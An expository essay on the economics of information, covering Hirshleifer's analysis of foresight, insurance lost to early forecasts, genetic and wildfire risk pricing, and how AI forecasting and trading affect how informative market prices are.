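People who only believe they know better than the market have the same motive to make the truth public, since each expects to be proved right. Hirshleifer illustrates this with a horse race that costs $100 to run. Knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society, because it helps to improve the breed. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which is too little for one owner to pay for the race alone.

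Two equally confident owners can split the cost of the race, each paying $50 and expecting to come out $40 ahead. They can't both be right, and the bets only move money between people, so the race leaves the community $95 worse off. If the owners had agreed about the horses, neither would have paid for the race. Disagreement can therefore lead people to spend far more on finding something out than the answer is worth, even when nobody has special knowledge.

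### Foreknowledge and discovery

Everyone will eventually learn what next year's weather is. Hirshleifer calls early knowledge of such things foreknowledge. Discovery, by contrast, is finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked for it, such as a physical law, a property of a material, the millionth digit of π or, on a small scale, the result of a horse race.

His main example of discovery is an alloy with a very high melting point, which would make cheap fusion power possible. If such an alloy can't exist, investors will never get news of that. They care about the chance that the alloy is possible and that someone makes it in time, which is lower than the chance that it is possible.

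Foreknowledge can only let people act sooner, whereas a discovery can give them something they would never have had. Discoverers still face the same temptation as the corn speculator, because they can buy assets that news of their discovery will make more valuable. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Whitney and some partners spent years and a good deal of money suing people who copied it, with little success. They could instead have bet on how the gin would change the prices of land that could grow cotton, of firms that stored and shipped cotton, and of enslaved people, whom the law treated as property.

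An invention saves resources, and it also moves wealth between people by changing prices. Patents are meant to reward the inventor for the saving. If a patent captured all of it, an inventor who also traded on the price changes would earn more than the invention was worth to society. The two effects can be very different in size. A minor improvement in locomotives might send a new railway along a different route and greatly change land values along both. Hirshleifer therefore doesn't conclude that inventors can do without patents. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, had limited money to bet with, would have found it hard to sell his secret to richer backers, and could not be sure that cotton prices would fall, because many other things affected them.

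*Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a post on an economist's blog, Uneasy Money, objects that this argument overstates the benefit of an invention by assuming that nobody else would have made it. If a rival would have built the gin five years later, Whitney gave the world only five extra years of its use. The objection makes the two kinds of knowledge harder to separate, because the value of a discovery that was coming anyway is only the value of having it sooner. However, the post goes too far in saying that the private incentive to discover always exceeds the social value, since Hirshleifer says only that it may.

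Most questions put to AI forecasters, such as who will win an election, call for foreknowledge. A forecast of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" is closer to discovery. Suppose investors cancel a proposed railway because a forecast shows it would lose money. The forecast may have saved the cost of building the railway, even though there will never be accounts to prove the forecast right and no bet on those accounts can pay out.

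### Would anyone trade with the speculator?

Fama and Laffer published a related analysis, *Information and Capital Markets*, in 1971. Hirshleifer notes that it stresses the different motives company insiders and outsiders have for producing information, and that it partly parallels his own analysis, though it doesn't model the whole economy. A decade later, Stiglitz directly attacked Hirshleifer's argument in a paper with the same title as Fama and Laffer's.

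Stiglitz begins with the people who sell to the speculator. They lose by trading, so they would do better to keep what they have. If they are more sophisticated, they will notice that someone is suddenly eager to buy good-year claims, guess why, and refuse to sell at the old price. Either way, the speculator has nobody to trade with.

He proves a general version for markets in which one person's gain is another's loss and the bets don't offset any other risk. Bets in such a market can't raise everyone's average income at once, and they make incomes more uncertain. At least one person must therefore be worse off, and a rational person who dislikes risk would decline to bet. An informed opponent offers a bet only when the odds favour the opponent, so an uninformed person should turn down every offer.

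So if people trade, some of them must be insuring themselves or making a mistake. Stiglitz thinks mistakes account for most stock market trading. Newcomers see that some speculators have done well, attribute this to skill, and assume they have it too. Those who lose for long enough give up, but others keep arriving.

In Hirshleifer's defence, each seller in a large community trades only a tiny amount, which at the original prices barely lowers their expected utility, so they have little reason to be careful. People also trade at bad prices, as the buyers of Kalshi's cheapest contracts did. The objection shows that a forecaster's profits must come from people like these, and real markets seem to have enough of them.

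### When people differ

Hirshleifer assumes everyone is identical to make the result easy to see. Verrecchia (1982), in *The Use of Mathematical Models in Financial Accounting*, reviewed a decade of papers that changed this and other assumptions, and used one example to show how much the result depends on them. Esther farms 3,000 acres on the east side of a mountain range and Wesley farms 3,000 on the west. Each summer it rains on only one side, either side is equally likely to get it, and each acre that gets rain produces a bushel of potatoes. By trading claims in advance, each farmer can be sure of 1,500 bushels.

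A weather forecaster then offers a free public forecast that gives a two-thirds chance of rain on one side. If the farmers have already traded claims that cover every combination of forecast and rain, the forecast changes nothing, as in the corn economy. If it arrives before they can trade, it keeps them from insuring against what it reveals and leaves both worse off. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

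The farmers might also choose where to plant after hearing the forecast. If it favours the east, Wesley plants only half of his own 3,000 acres and helps Esther plant another 1,500. The expected harvest rises from 3,000 bushels to 3,500, but one time in three the rain falls in the west and the island harvests only 1,500. Some researchers Verrecchia reviews would say the forecast has social value because it raises the expected harvest. Others would say it has none, because they require an improvement whatever the weather. Verrecchia complains that papers since 1971 had added little to the finding that public information redistributes wealth.

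Stiglitz found a more useful consequence of differences between people. Some information ranks assets, such as news that one company will earn more than another. Other information matches assets to people. Suppose a company might be using either of two production techniques, and some investors think the first is very profitable. Most investors think the two are equally good, and they set the share price. If investors learn that the company uses the first technique, those who favor it buy shares and expect to be better off. Nobody else loses, and the price doesn't move.

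When news doesn't move a share's price, a speculator can't profit from it and the company gains nothing by publishing it. Stiglitz therefore expects too much spending on information that ranks assets and too little on information that matches them to people. This suggests that AI forecasters will be able to profit by trading on forecasts of which share will rise, but not on forecasts that help people choose what suits them. The people who use that second kind of forecast would have to pay for it.

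### Which assumptions fail for an AI forecaster?

The corn speculator knows the weather for certain, but an AI forecaster gives probabilities. Suppose the private forecast is right 80% of the time in both kinds of year. Swapping claims is then worth as much to the speculator as 9.7% more corn at both dates, compared with 40% when the weather is known for certain. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, swapping is worth about 1%, and in every case the community gains nothing.

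The corn speculator is also the only person who knows what will happen. Stiglitz objects that if two people learned the same thing and competed, they would immediately bid the price of the claims that will pay off up to its final level, so neither would profit and both would have paid for their research. This applies to AI forecasters that anyone can hire. If thousands of customers buy the same forecast and trade on it, the price soon reflects it, and only the quickest of them gain. Someone who keeps a better system private is closer to the corn speculator. Stiglitz's argument also holds only if the informed traders have enough money to move the price, which two people with 200 units each could not do in a community of thousands.

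Capital matters for the same reason. Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor who knows something valuable may have only a "puny wealth endowment" to bet with. A large fund that owns an AI forecaster has enough capital, but its own orders move the price. A corn speculator rich enough to keep buying would push the price of good-year claims from 0.3 towards 0.5, and the profit on each further claim would shrink, reaching zero at 0.5.

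The assumption of perfect markets has changed most since 1971. Whitney could bet on the price of cotton, but not on the gin's effect alone. Event contracts now let a trader bet on one event without taking on many unrelated risks, which makes it easier to profit from a narrow forecast. Trading costs can still cancel the profit from a small advantage, so some private foreknowledge that would be profitable in the corn economy isn't profitable on an exchange.

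Traders who use the same AI forecaster can also share its mistakes. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) models traders whose information comes partly from common sources, so their errors overlap. Each trader states how much they would buy at every possible price. How much of the asset each trader ends up with matters to society because supplying and trading it has real costs. Information can therefore be useful to society even though nobody in the model plants anything.

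A trader who acts strongly on private information makes the price more informative for everyone else but earns nothing for informing them, so traders tend to react too little to what they know. But errors in a trader's information also move the price and change how much other people buy, leaving some with too much of the asset and others with too little. This second effect leads traders to react too much. It is stronger than the first when traders buy less as the price rises, and weaker when they buy more because they take a high price as a sign of value. Pavan and colleagues find that traders can spend either too much or too little on information, whereas in the corn economy, where nobody can plant, any spending on it is too much.

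## Can a better forecast leave everyone worse off?

A forecast can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured themselves. This loss of insurance is called the Hirshleifer effect, and it requires people whose risks differ, like Verrecchia's two potato farmers. In Hirshleifer's corn economy, a public forecast did no harm because everyone faced the same risk and had nobody to insure with. Some economists also use the name for the finding that foresight can enrich its owner without helping anyone else, but here it means only the loss of insurance, which a public announcement can cause without giving anyone a trading profit.

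### How a forecast destroys insurance

Next year, either Ana will earn 150 and Ben 50, or Ana will earn 50 and Ben 150, with equal odds. If they agree now that whoever earns more will give the other 50, both end up with 100 either way.

Suppose instead that a forecaster names Ana as the lucky one before they have agreed on anything. She now knows she will earn 150 and that the agreement would cost her 50, so she refuses to sign. Ben can't tempt her with a better offer, because she is certain not to need his help. She gets 150 and he gets 50.

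With the logarithmic utility of the corn economy, an even chance of 150 or 50 is as good as a sure income of √(150 × 50) = 86.6. Before they know whom the forecast will favour, each person would therefore give up as much as 13.4 to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer wrote that people in this position "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the future before they trade. Everyone is worse off only as judged before they know which side of the forecast they will be on, since Ana is glad of the news afterwards.

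A less accurate forecast does less damage because Ana and Ben can still insure against the remaining uncertainty. If the forecast gives Ana an 80% chance of being lucky, her expected income is 130 and Ben's is 70, and a fair contract can guarantee them those amounts.

| The forecast is right | Favoured person gets | Other person gets | Equivalent sure income, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
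| 60% of the time | 110 | 90 | 99.5 |
| 80% of the time | 130 | 70 | 95.4 |
| 90% of the time | 140 | 60 | 91.7 |
| 100% of the time | 150 | 50 | 86.6 |

The first ten points of accuracy leave each of them worse off by 0.5, and the last ten by 5.1. Crude forecasts barely disturb an insurance market, so decades of using them without harm are poor evidence that a much better forecast will be harmless.

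Too much information can also hurt investors even when they lose no insurance. In *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011) model an entrepreneur who auctions shares in a project to cautious investors. A credit rating makes the project's payout less uncertain, so investors bid more for the shares and earn less for bearing the risk. Each investor wants to know more, but investors as a group do better when all of them know less. Part of their loss goes to the entrepreneur through the higher share price, whereas nobody gains what Ana and Ben lose beforehand.

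### When the harm disappears

If Ana and Ben sign before the announcement, both still get 100 whatever the news is. Hirshleifer thought this case was more realistic, since people trade all the time and prices already reflect what the public knows. But some people can't sign early enough. Nobody can buy insurance against their own genes before birth, and a homeowner who renews a policy every year faces a new price whenever the insurer's forecasts improve.

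A long-term contract solves this only if both sides have to keep it. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) describes critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when doctors diagnose a listed disease. A typical policy sets its premiums in advance and guarantees renewal up to a maximum age, often 65, so the insurer can't raise the price when a customer's prospects worsen, but the customer can still stop paying. If people with good news leave, as Ana would like to, the insurer keeps the people with bad news at a premium that no longer covers their claims.

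The harm can also disappear if the forecast lets people prevent some of the loss. Suppose Ana and Ben can each spend 20 on a precaution that saves part of the 100 the unlucky one would otherwise lose. Without a forecast, both have to spend the 20 to make sure the unlucky one is protected, so the precaution pays only if it saves more than 40. With a forecast, only the unlucky one has to spend it.

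If the precaution saves 30, the forecast raises their joint income from 200 to 210, but Ana ends up with 150 and Ben with 60. Before they know who will be lucky, that prospect is worth the same to each of them as a sure 94.9, which is less than the 100 each would have without the forecast. Both are therefore worse off. The forecast makes them better off only if the unlucky person ends up with more than 66.7, because √(150 × 66.7) = 100. The precaution would have to save more than 36.7 for that to happen.

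| The precaution saves | No forecast | Forecast first, then contract | Contract first, then forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86.6 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 94.9 | 105 |
| 36.7 | 100 | 100 | 108.3 |
| 60 | 110 | 116.2 | 120 |

Contracting first is better in every row, provided the contract also shares the cost of the precaution. Otherwise Ben wouldn't take the precaution even if warned, because he would spend 20 and get back only 15 of the 30 it adds to the shared pot.

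### Fire models and home insurance

Home insurers now use simulation models that combine hazards, such as the likely spread of a wildfire, with details of each building, such as its roof. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) starts from a market in which neither owners nor insurers can tell which homes are more likely to burn, so everyone pays the same price for the same cover. A model that sorts homes by risk affects their owners as the forecaster affected Ana and Ben. Owners can also use it to learn where precautions are worthwhile. When everyone pays the same price, owners in dangerous places do too little to protect their homes and owners in safe places do too much.

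To measure both effects, they used a commercial model's estimates for about 100,000 Californian homes, weighted to represent 2.7 million. The average expected fire loss was about $218 a year, but the median was only about $60, because a small share of homes accounts for most of the risk. They compared a single price for the whole market with prices set for smaller and smaller areas. Pricing by neighbourhood (4,955 areas) would cut the median owner's premium by $172 a year and hardly change it for an owner at the 75th percentile. It would add $843 at the 95th percentile and $2,001 at the 99th.

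The precaution they studied was replacing wood mulch close to the house with gravel, and ten feet of wooden fence with fire-resistant panels. Drawing on past fires, they assumed that this lowers a home's chance of being destroyed in a fire by 12 percentage points. With a single price, almost no owner of a high-risk home would save enough on premiums to justify the work. With a separate price for each of 12,290 small grid squares, enough owners would do it to cut expected fire losses from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion, at a cost of $1.7 billion. The net gain of $1.6 billion is about $590 per home, or about $35 a year over the 40 years they assume the work lasts.

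Boomhower and Fowlie don't put a dollar value on the lost insurance, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. The premium changes have a standard deviation of around $500 a year. A household with logarithmic utility and $80,000 a year to spend would pay only about $500² / (2 × $80,000) ≈ $1.60 a year to avoid a gamble of that size. Ana and Ben lost so much because half of their expected income depended on the forecast, while a fire premium is a small part of most household budgets. Even if owners took far fewer precautions than Boomhower and Fowlie assume, the gain could still exceed the loss for a typical household.

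The stronger objection is that finer pricing would favor richer households. Per dollar of rebuilding cost, households in the top tenth of the national income distribution face roughly half the fire risk of those in the bottom four tenths. Finer pricing would save the wealthiest households about $100 a year on average and cost poorer ones about $10. Owners at the 99th percentile would pay an extra $2,001 a year, which over 40 years is worth about $34,000 today at the study's 5% discount rate. A family that can't afford the new premium may lose its cover.

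Homeowners can also lose cover because some insurers have worse models than others. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, found that Californian insurers with coarser measures of fire risk charge relatively high prices in risky areas or don't serve them at all. An insurer with a coarse model tends to win the customers it has underpriced, because better-informed rivals charge them more. Better forecasts at one company can therefore drive another out of a neighbourhood, even if no home there has become more likely to burn.

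Flood insurance offers some evidence that owners and builders respond to finer prices. In 2021 the US government's flood programme replaced broad zones with premiums for individual properties. Boomhower and Fowlie cite work suggesting that the change is steering construction away from hazardous places. The reform also changed the average premium, so it is hard to tell how much of the response came from finer pricing rather than higher prices.

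### Genetic tests that insurers may not use

A law could forbid insurers to use a forecast when setting prices, but insurance can still collapse if customers know what the forecast says about them. Imagine a town full of people like Ana and Ben, half of whom will lose 100. An insurer that charges everyone 50 breaks even if everyone buys. Once people know from a perfect forecast whether they will lose, the lucky half doesn't buy. Every remaining customer is certain to claim 100, so the premium has to rise to 100 and the insurance is worthless. Economists call this adverse selection, and with a perfect forecast it leaves people exactly as badly off as the Hirshleifer effect does.

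The size of the problem depends on how accurate genetic predictions are. A polygenic index adds up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a common disease, decades before it appears. Azevedo and colleagues used genetic data and medical records from nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a research database, to study what would happen if customers knew their indexes and insurers couldn't use them. They looked at people whom an insurer would put in the same price class because their risk, estimated without genetic information, was within 25% of the average.

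Men in that class had an average 5.2% risk of prostate cancer before age 65. Future indexes will be more accurate, and the researchers set lower and upper bounds on that accuracy using estimates of how much of each disease genes explain. Even at the lower bound, a man at the 5th percentile of the class would know his risk was 0.4% and a man at the 95th percentile would know his was 16.5%, but both would pay the same premium.

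The researchers summarise the problem with an "implicit tax", roughly the surcharge that customers pay because other buyers at the same price are riskier than they are. They report the smallest surcharge faced by anyone in the safer 80% of the class. For a policy that covers six diseases in men, this surcharge is 9% if nobody knows their index, 31% if everyone knows today's index, and between 54% and 244% with future indexes. The 31% is similar to the levels that the economist Nathaniel Hendren found in insurance markets that still worked. The levels with future indexes are similar to or higher than those in markets that had collapsed.

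Another model estimates how these surcharges would affect sales. It uses American survey data on heart conditions, and the researchers set it so that 30% of people buy cover when nobody knows their index. The share falls to 21.4% with today's indexes and to zero with future ones. The result depends on how many people take the tests. If only one person in ten did, there would be little adverse selection even with future indexes, but if half did, single-disease policies would be in trouble. The model also assumes that customers weigh the genetic and other evidence rationally, which real people may not do. Some do act on genetic news, though. In work the researchers cite, carriers of the variant that causes Huntington's disease were five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance.

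Many governments have chosen a ban anyway, because people who fear higher premiums may avoid tests that could save their lives. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) gives this reason for a law against using genetic test results to deny or limit life insurance. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) reports that the law starts on 8 October 2026 and that a breach is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent.

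Under the Australian law, insurers can still consider diagnosed diseases and family history, as Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's genetic discrimination ban* explains. Customers can also volunteer a genetic test result in writing, and insurers may use it if it doesn't worsen the offer. That exception could weaken the law's protection. If insurers offer lower premiums for good results, people with good results will disclose them, the remaining customers will be riskier on average, and their premiums will rise even though no insurer has seen a bad result.

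### Insurers who know more than their customers

The genetic problem arises because customers know something that insurers don't. Machine learning can reverse this by letting an insurer with data on millions of people predict a customer's risk better than the customer can. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a single insurer in this position.

In the model, customers know whether their own habits are healthy, but nobody observes whether a customer has a physical vulnerability. Only the insurer knows, from its data, how strongly bad habits and vulnerability are correlated. People with bad habits have higher expected losses when the correlation is high, but people with good habits do when it is low enough, because they are more often vulnerable. At one value in between, both groups have the same expected loss, so customers can't learn anything about their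 risk from their own habits.

The insurer earns most when customers believe that the correlation has this middle value. It can then sell everyone full cover at a price that leaves them no better off than if they were uninsured. When customers know that one group is riskier, the insurer has to offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Partial cover has to be unattractive enough that risky customers don't choose it. If the two groups are equally large, the safer group goes without cover for a fraction Δ/η of its loss, where Δ is the gap between the groups' expected losses and η combines the variability of losses with the customers' dislike of risk.

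The insurer must therefore choose between hiding what it knows and using it to tailor prices, since a tailored menu reveals the information. If customers are fully rational, the insurer does best by offering a single full-cover contract when the correlation falls within a range around the middle value, and revealing the correlation when it falls outside that range. Rational customers limit the deception because their beliefs must match the average of the hidden cases.

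Customers who believe whatever the insurer tells them do much worse, because the insurer reports the opposite of the truth. It sells generous cover at a high price to people who are unlikely to claim, and little cover to people who are likely to. The insurer also makes more profit on average, though not in every case, when customers ignore the clues in the menu. The paper is pure theory, but it suggests a test. If real customers miss these clues, the people with the most cover should be those least likely to claim.

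In this model, a rival that lacks the data but offers ordinary policies helps customers and raises the total gain from insurance. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers but lowers the total gain. Once the correlation is public, the insurer offers the menu again in cases where it would have given everyone full cover, so the safer group loses part of its insurance. Customers keep more money but have less protection, which is related to the Hirshleifer effect.

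California's Safer from Wildfires rules require home insurers to publicly disclose their risk data and the factors behind their decisions. Sproul (2025), in *Safer from Wildfires*, expects this to help owners and the government reduce fire risk. This is compatible with the model, where publishing a health correlation has no such benefit because nobody can reduce a loss.

### Should the law stop insurers from using predictions?

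Banning insurers from using a prediction is most useful when the prediction matters more to the customer than to the insurer. A genetic warning can lead to earlier screening or treatment, and people who avoid the test for fear of how insurers will use it lose that benefit. While few people know their polygenic index, a ban protects testing with little harm to the insurance market. Azevedo and colleagues expect that harm to grow as tests improve and spread, and conclude that a simple ban is sometimes worse for everyone than an alternative policy. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden already limit the harm by letting insurers use some genetic information for large policies or certain disorders. Customers with bad results would gain most from hiding them when buying large policies.

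For fire risk, the arguments favour letting insurers use the models. Owners can act on the information, a uniform price hides it from them, and the lost insurance seems small for a household of ordinary means. A rule that keeps premiums low in dangerous areas may also lead insurers to leave. Sproul proposes requiring insurers to offer fire cover in high-risk areas and owners there to buy it, so that neither can leave the market.

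If Ana and Ben both have to buy the same policy at the same price, they get 100 each even after a perfect forecast. But the price then gives neither of them a reason to take precautions, and Ana has to pay for Ben's bad luck.

Boomhower and Fowlie suggest letting premiums reflect risk and helping the most exposed households with subsidies and grants for precautions. In the example, Ana would pay Ben 50 after the forecast, whatever he does next. He then has 100, and if he spends 20 to save 30, he keeps the whole gain and ends with 110. The payment replaces the insurance and preserves his incentive to take precautions, but a government would need the same forecast to decide who should get it. If the government pays anyone who lives in a dangerous place, including people who move there later, it also subsidises building where fires are most likely.

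## Do trades based on AI forecasts help others decide?

The trader who bet on a perfect frost forecast left the community $5 poorer, assuming nobody learned anything from the trade. But buying frost contracts pushes their price up, and a grower who sees it climb from $30 towards $100 in the afternoon can get ready to protect the crop. If the price reflects the whole forecast in time, each grower who checks the price saves an average of $14 a night, the same as if the grower had bought the forecast. With one such grower, the community gains $9 instead of losing $5, and with a hundred it gains $1,395.

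The main defence of trading on foresight is that it moves prices in ways that help other people make decisions. Economists often trace this argument to Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people and pass it on to anyone making a decision. The argument matters most for the stock market, where most trades only move shares between investors and bring the company no money. If those trades help the rest of the economy, it is largely through what managers, lenders and governments learn from share prices.

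### Why a price can't reveal everything

If frost contract prices always reflected the best available forecast, that forecast would give traders no edge. Nobody would buy it, so prices could not reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

Traders in the model can buy a share whose future payoff has two parts. Any trader can pay for a forecast that reveals the first part early, but nobody can foresee the second. Traders who don't pay can still look at the price, which rises when the forecast buyers expect a high payoff. But the price also moves when the number of shares on offer changes for unrelated reasons, such as people selling to pay for a house. Because of this noise, traders who see only the price can't work out exactly what the forecast buyers know.

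When all the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the forecast is worth

(1/2γ) × ln(variance without the forecast / variance with the forecast)

to a trader with risk aversion γ. The variance measures how uncertain the trader still is about the payoff, and "without the forecast" means after reading the price, which is free. If the forecast is worth more than it costs, more traders buy it. Their trades make the price more revealing, which lowers the value of the forecast until it equals the cost.

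Suppose a share's payoff has a variance of 100, so it typically lands about $10 from its average, and the forecast cuts the variance to 50. The traders have a risk aversion of 0.001 per dollar, so they would pay about $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. Before anyone buys the forecast, the price contains no information from it, so the first buyer gains 500 × ln(100/50) = $347. If the forecast costs $100, traders keep buying it until the gain, 500 × ln(variance/50), falls to $100, where the variance is what remains for someone who sees only the price. This happens at a variance of 61.1. The price alone then removes 38.9 of the 50 points of variance that the forecast would remove, or 78%.

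| The forecast costs | Traders who buy it | Variance left for price readers | Share of the forecast that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $347 or more | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| $300 | 7% | 91.1 | 18% |
| $100 | 27% | 61.1 | 78% |
| $10 | 98% | 51.0 | 98% |

The second column assumes that the supply of shares typically varies by 20 per trader. If it varied by 40, twice as many traders would buy the $100 forecast, but the price would still reveal 78% of it. The extra variation hides more of what the buyers know, which makes the forecast more valuable and attracts just enough new buyers to keep the price as revealing as before.

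In this model, cheap AI forecasts seem to support the defence that trades based on them help others decide. Cutting the cost of a forecast from $100 to $10 makes the market price reveal nearly everything in the forecast. It also removes most of the profit, since a forecast worth $347 to a lone buyer is worth $10 once almost everyone has it. Grossman and Stiglitz expect little trading in such a market, because most people believe the same thing.

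Without noise, no number of buyers is stable. If anyone buys the $100 forecast, the market price reveals all of it, and every buyer would do better to stop paying and read the price. If nobody buys, the first buyer can get a forecast worth $347 for $100. So a market can't have perfectly informative prices if the information costs money.

Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society is better off when prices reveal more information. In their model, traders who buy the forecast are no better off than those who only read the price, because their extra gain equals the cost of the forecast. The share also pays the same whatever its price, so nobody uses the price to decide whether to plant, lend or build. The model therefore leaves out the benefit to growers in the frost example.

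### Prices that predict and prices that inform

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of price efficiency. Forecasting price efficiency is how well a price predicts an asset's future value. Revelatory price efficiency is the extent to which a price reveals information that decision makers need and don't already have.

On 4 February 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, had offered to buy eBay, and ICE's shares fell 7.5%. Two days later they fell almost another 3%. ICE then dropped the idea, citing conversations with investors, and its shares recovered about 3% that evening, according to Goldstein (2022), in *Information in Financial Markets and Its Real Effects*. ICE's managers may have learned from the falling share price that many investors thought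 eBay was worth less to ICE than it would cost.

Now suppose an AI forecaster had predicted ICE's quarterly earnings a week before the announcement, and traders had bought the shares. The trades would have improved forecasting efficiency by making the price a better guide to ICE's value, but they wouldn't have helped the managers make decisions, because the managers could already see how the quarter had gone.

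In the eBay story, ICE's managers may instead have learned nothing and only wanted to stop the shares from falling, perhaps because their own pay depended on the price. Bond and colleagues treat this as a second way prices affect companies. This effect can also be useful, since managers whose pay follows an accurate price have more reason to run the company well.

Bond and colleagues compare the two kinds of efficiency to Hirshleifer's foreknowledge and discovery, but the match is loose. A forecast of tonight's frost is a clear case of foreknowledge, since everyone will know by morning, yet a grower can learn something useful from the price of a frost contract this afternoon. Whether a price is revelatory depends on who reads it, what they already know and whether they still have time to act.

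A price can predict perfectly and still lack the information a decision-maker needs. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $100 if the bank is sound and $60 if it has moderate losses. If its losses are severe, the government will rescue it, which also leaves the shares worth $60. Traders who know the size of the losses will price the shares correctly in every case. But a government that sees a price of $60 can't tell whether the bank needs rescuing.

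Traders can also lose the profit from useful information when others act on it. Suppose a trader learns that a company's new project will fail and bets against the shares. The price falls, the managers respond by cancelling the project, and the shares recover, so the trader loses the bet despite having saved the company money. Bond and colleagues describe a model in which traders therefore hold back from trading on bad news but trade freely on good news. In another model, a trader with no information profits by betting against a company, because the bet leads its managers to cancel a good project and the company loses value.

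The frost contract doesn't have this problem, because covering the crop doesn't stop the frost. If nobody can influence an event, a forecaster who trades on it collects the full profit however many people act on the price. A contract on crop failure would be different, since growers who saw its price rise would protect the crop and the forecaster would lose the bet. Trading therefore best rewards warnings about events that people can prepare for but can't prevent.

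### Do managers learn from prices?

Good prospects raise both a company's share price and its investment, so the link between the two doesn't show that managers learn from the price. Researchers therefore test whether the link is stronger where managers should have more to learn. In 2005 Luo found that companies were much more likely to cancel a takeover after a poor market reaction if the deal was still easy to reverse and investors plausibly knew something the managers didn't. A smaller study in 1991 had found no such pattern. In 2007 Chen, Goldstein and Jiang found that investment follows the share price more closely when trading puts more private information into the price. Other research found that investment also follows the price more closely at companies whose shares trade in two markets.

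Goldstein reports a survey of 3,626 Chinese public companies, almost all of which replied. The vast majority said they cared about their share price, most often because they learned from it or because it affected their financing. Managers' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their actions, but the survey results are consistent with the studies of investment.

The best-known sceptical finding is from 1990, when Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that share returns explained little of companies' investment after accounting for sales and cash flow. They concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply by comparing managers to a pilot who can see the ground and rarely learns anything from the instruments, but who may avoid a crash because of a rare warning. They add that the 1990 method would miss a case like ICE's, where the price falls, the company cancels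 its plan and the price recovers. Their reply is convincing about the method, but it doesn't show how often such warnings occur.

Lenders and governments also use prices. Share prices influence credit-rating agencies, whose decisions affect how easily a company can borrow, and bank regulators follow the prices of bank shares. But a regulator who can rely on these prices has less reason to investigate a bank directly, and in some models ends up knowing less in total. In weather forecasting, Roll found in 1984 that prices in futures markets could improve on conventional meteorological forecasts.

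People who learn from prices can also be misled by them. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares regardless of the companies' prospects, which pushes the share prices down. Research that Goldstein cites found that companies cut their own investment when such sales lowered the share prices of similar companies, because managers couldn't tell a forced sale from bad news.

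For each year from 1960, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, measured how well differences in American companies' share prices predicted differences in their later earnings, after allowing for current earnings and industry. Among companies in the S&P 500 index, prices in 2010 were 60% more informative about earnings three years ahead than prices in 1960, and 80% more informative about earnings five years ahead. The improvement was modest for earnings one year ahead.

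This measures forecasting efficiency, which could have risen simply because companies now publish more about themselves. Bai and colleagues give several reasons to think investors also produced more information of their own. Companies' spending on research and development came to follow share prices more closely, though spending on buildings and equipment didn't. Investment also became a better predictor of later earnings, which suggests managers were making better-informed choices. The gains were larger for companies with more professional investors and for fast-growing companies, which are hard for insiders to value.

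They acknowledge that none of these tests is perfect. For companies outside the S&P 500, prices seemed to become less informative. They attribute this to a large change in the kinds of companies on the market. The study shows that prices improved during decades of cheaper computing, but its data end in 2014, so it can't show what happens when language models trade.

### How better analysis can crowd out new facts

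The earnings forecast and the investors' view of eBay added different kinds of information to ICE's price. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models this difference. One investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in public reports. Both may profit and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that was missing from the public record.

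In the model, all investors have the same public record, and each also has an imperfect private clue about the economy. A better AI system can extract more from the record, but it has no effect on the quality of the clues. An investor's trade responds to a private clue by the amount

β / (γv)

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, γ is risk aversion and v is the variance that remains after the forecast.

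Better analysis of public records lowers β because it leaves less uncertainty for a private report to resolve, even if the report is just as accurate. Suppose investors want to estimate a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and a private report estimates it with a typical error of 0.7. With no other information, the best forecast moves by 0.67 for every point the report moves. It moves by 0.52 if the public record contains two independent observations with typical errors of 1.5, and by 0.24 if it contains twelve.

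Better analysis also lowers v, which has the opposite effect, because investors who face less risk place larger bets. In Shimao's main example, 55% of investors upgrade from using only current economic indicators to also using those from three earlier periods. Their β falls from 0.197 to 0.125 and their v falls from 0.411 to 0.328, so their trades respond about a fifth less to private clues. Shimao proves that this response always falls when investors first adopt a better system, provided that the clues concern the same thing that drives the payoff and the systems fit their forecasts properly. If public analysis also predicts some other part of the payoff, the response can rise or fall.

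Private clues reach other people only through trades. Each clue is unreliable, but when many investors trade on their own clues, the errors cancel and their combined orders reflect the truth. Unrelated trading obscures this information, and the same amount of unrelated trading hides more of it when investors respond less to their clues.

Shimao uses precision to measure how clearly the price shows private information. Precision is the squared strength of investors' combined response to that information, divided by the variance of unrelated trading. It falls from 2.47 before the upgrade to 2.26 when the better systems first trade, then to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their systems on the new prices, a total loss of 16%. For someone who has already done all the public analysis, the typical error in reading private information from the price rises from 0.64 to 0.69.

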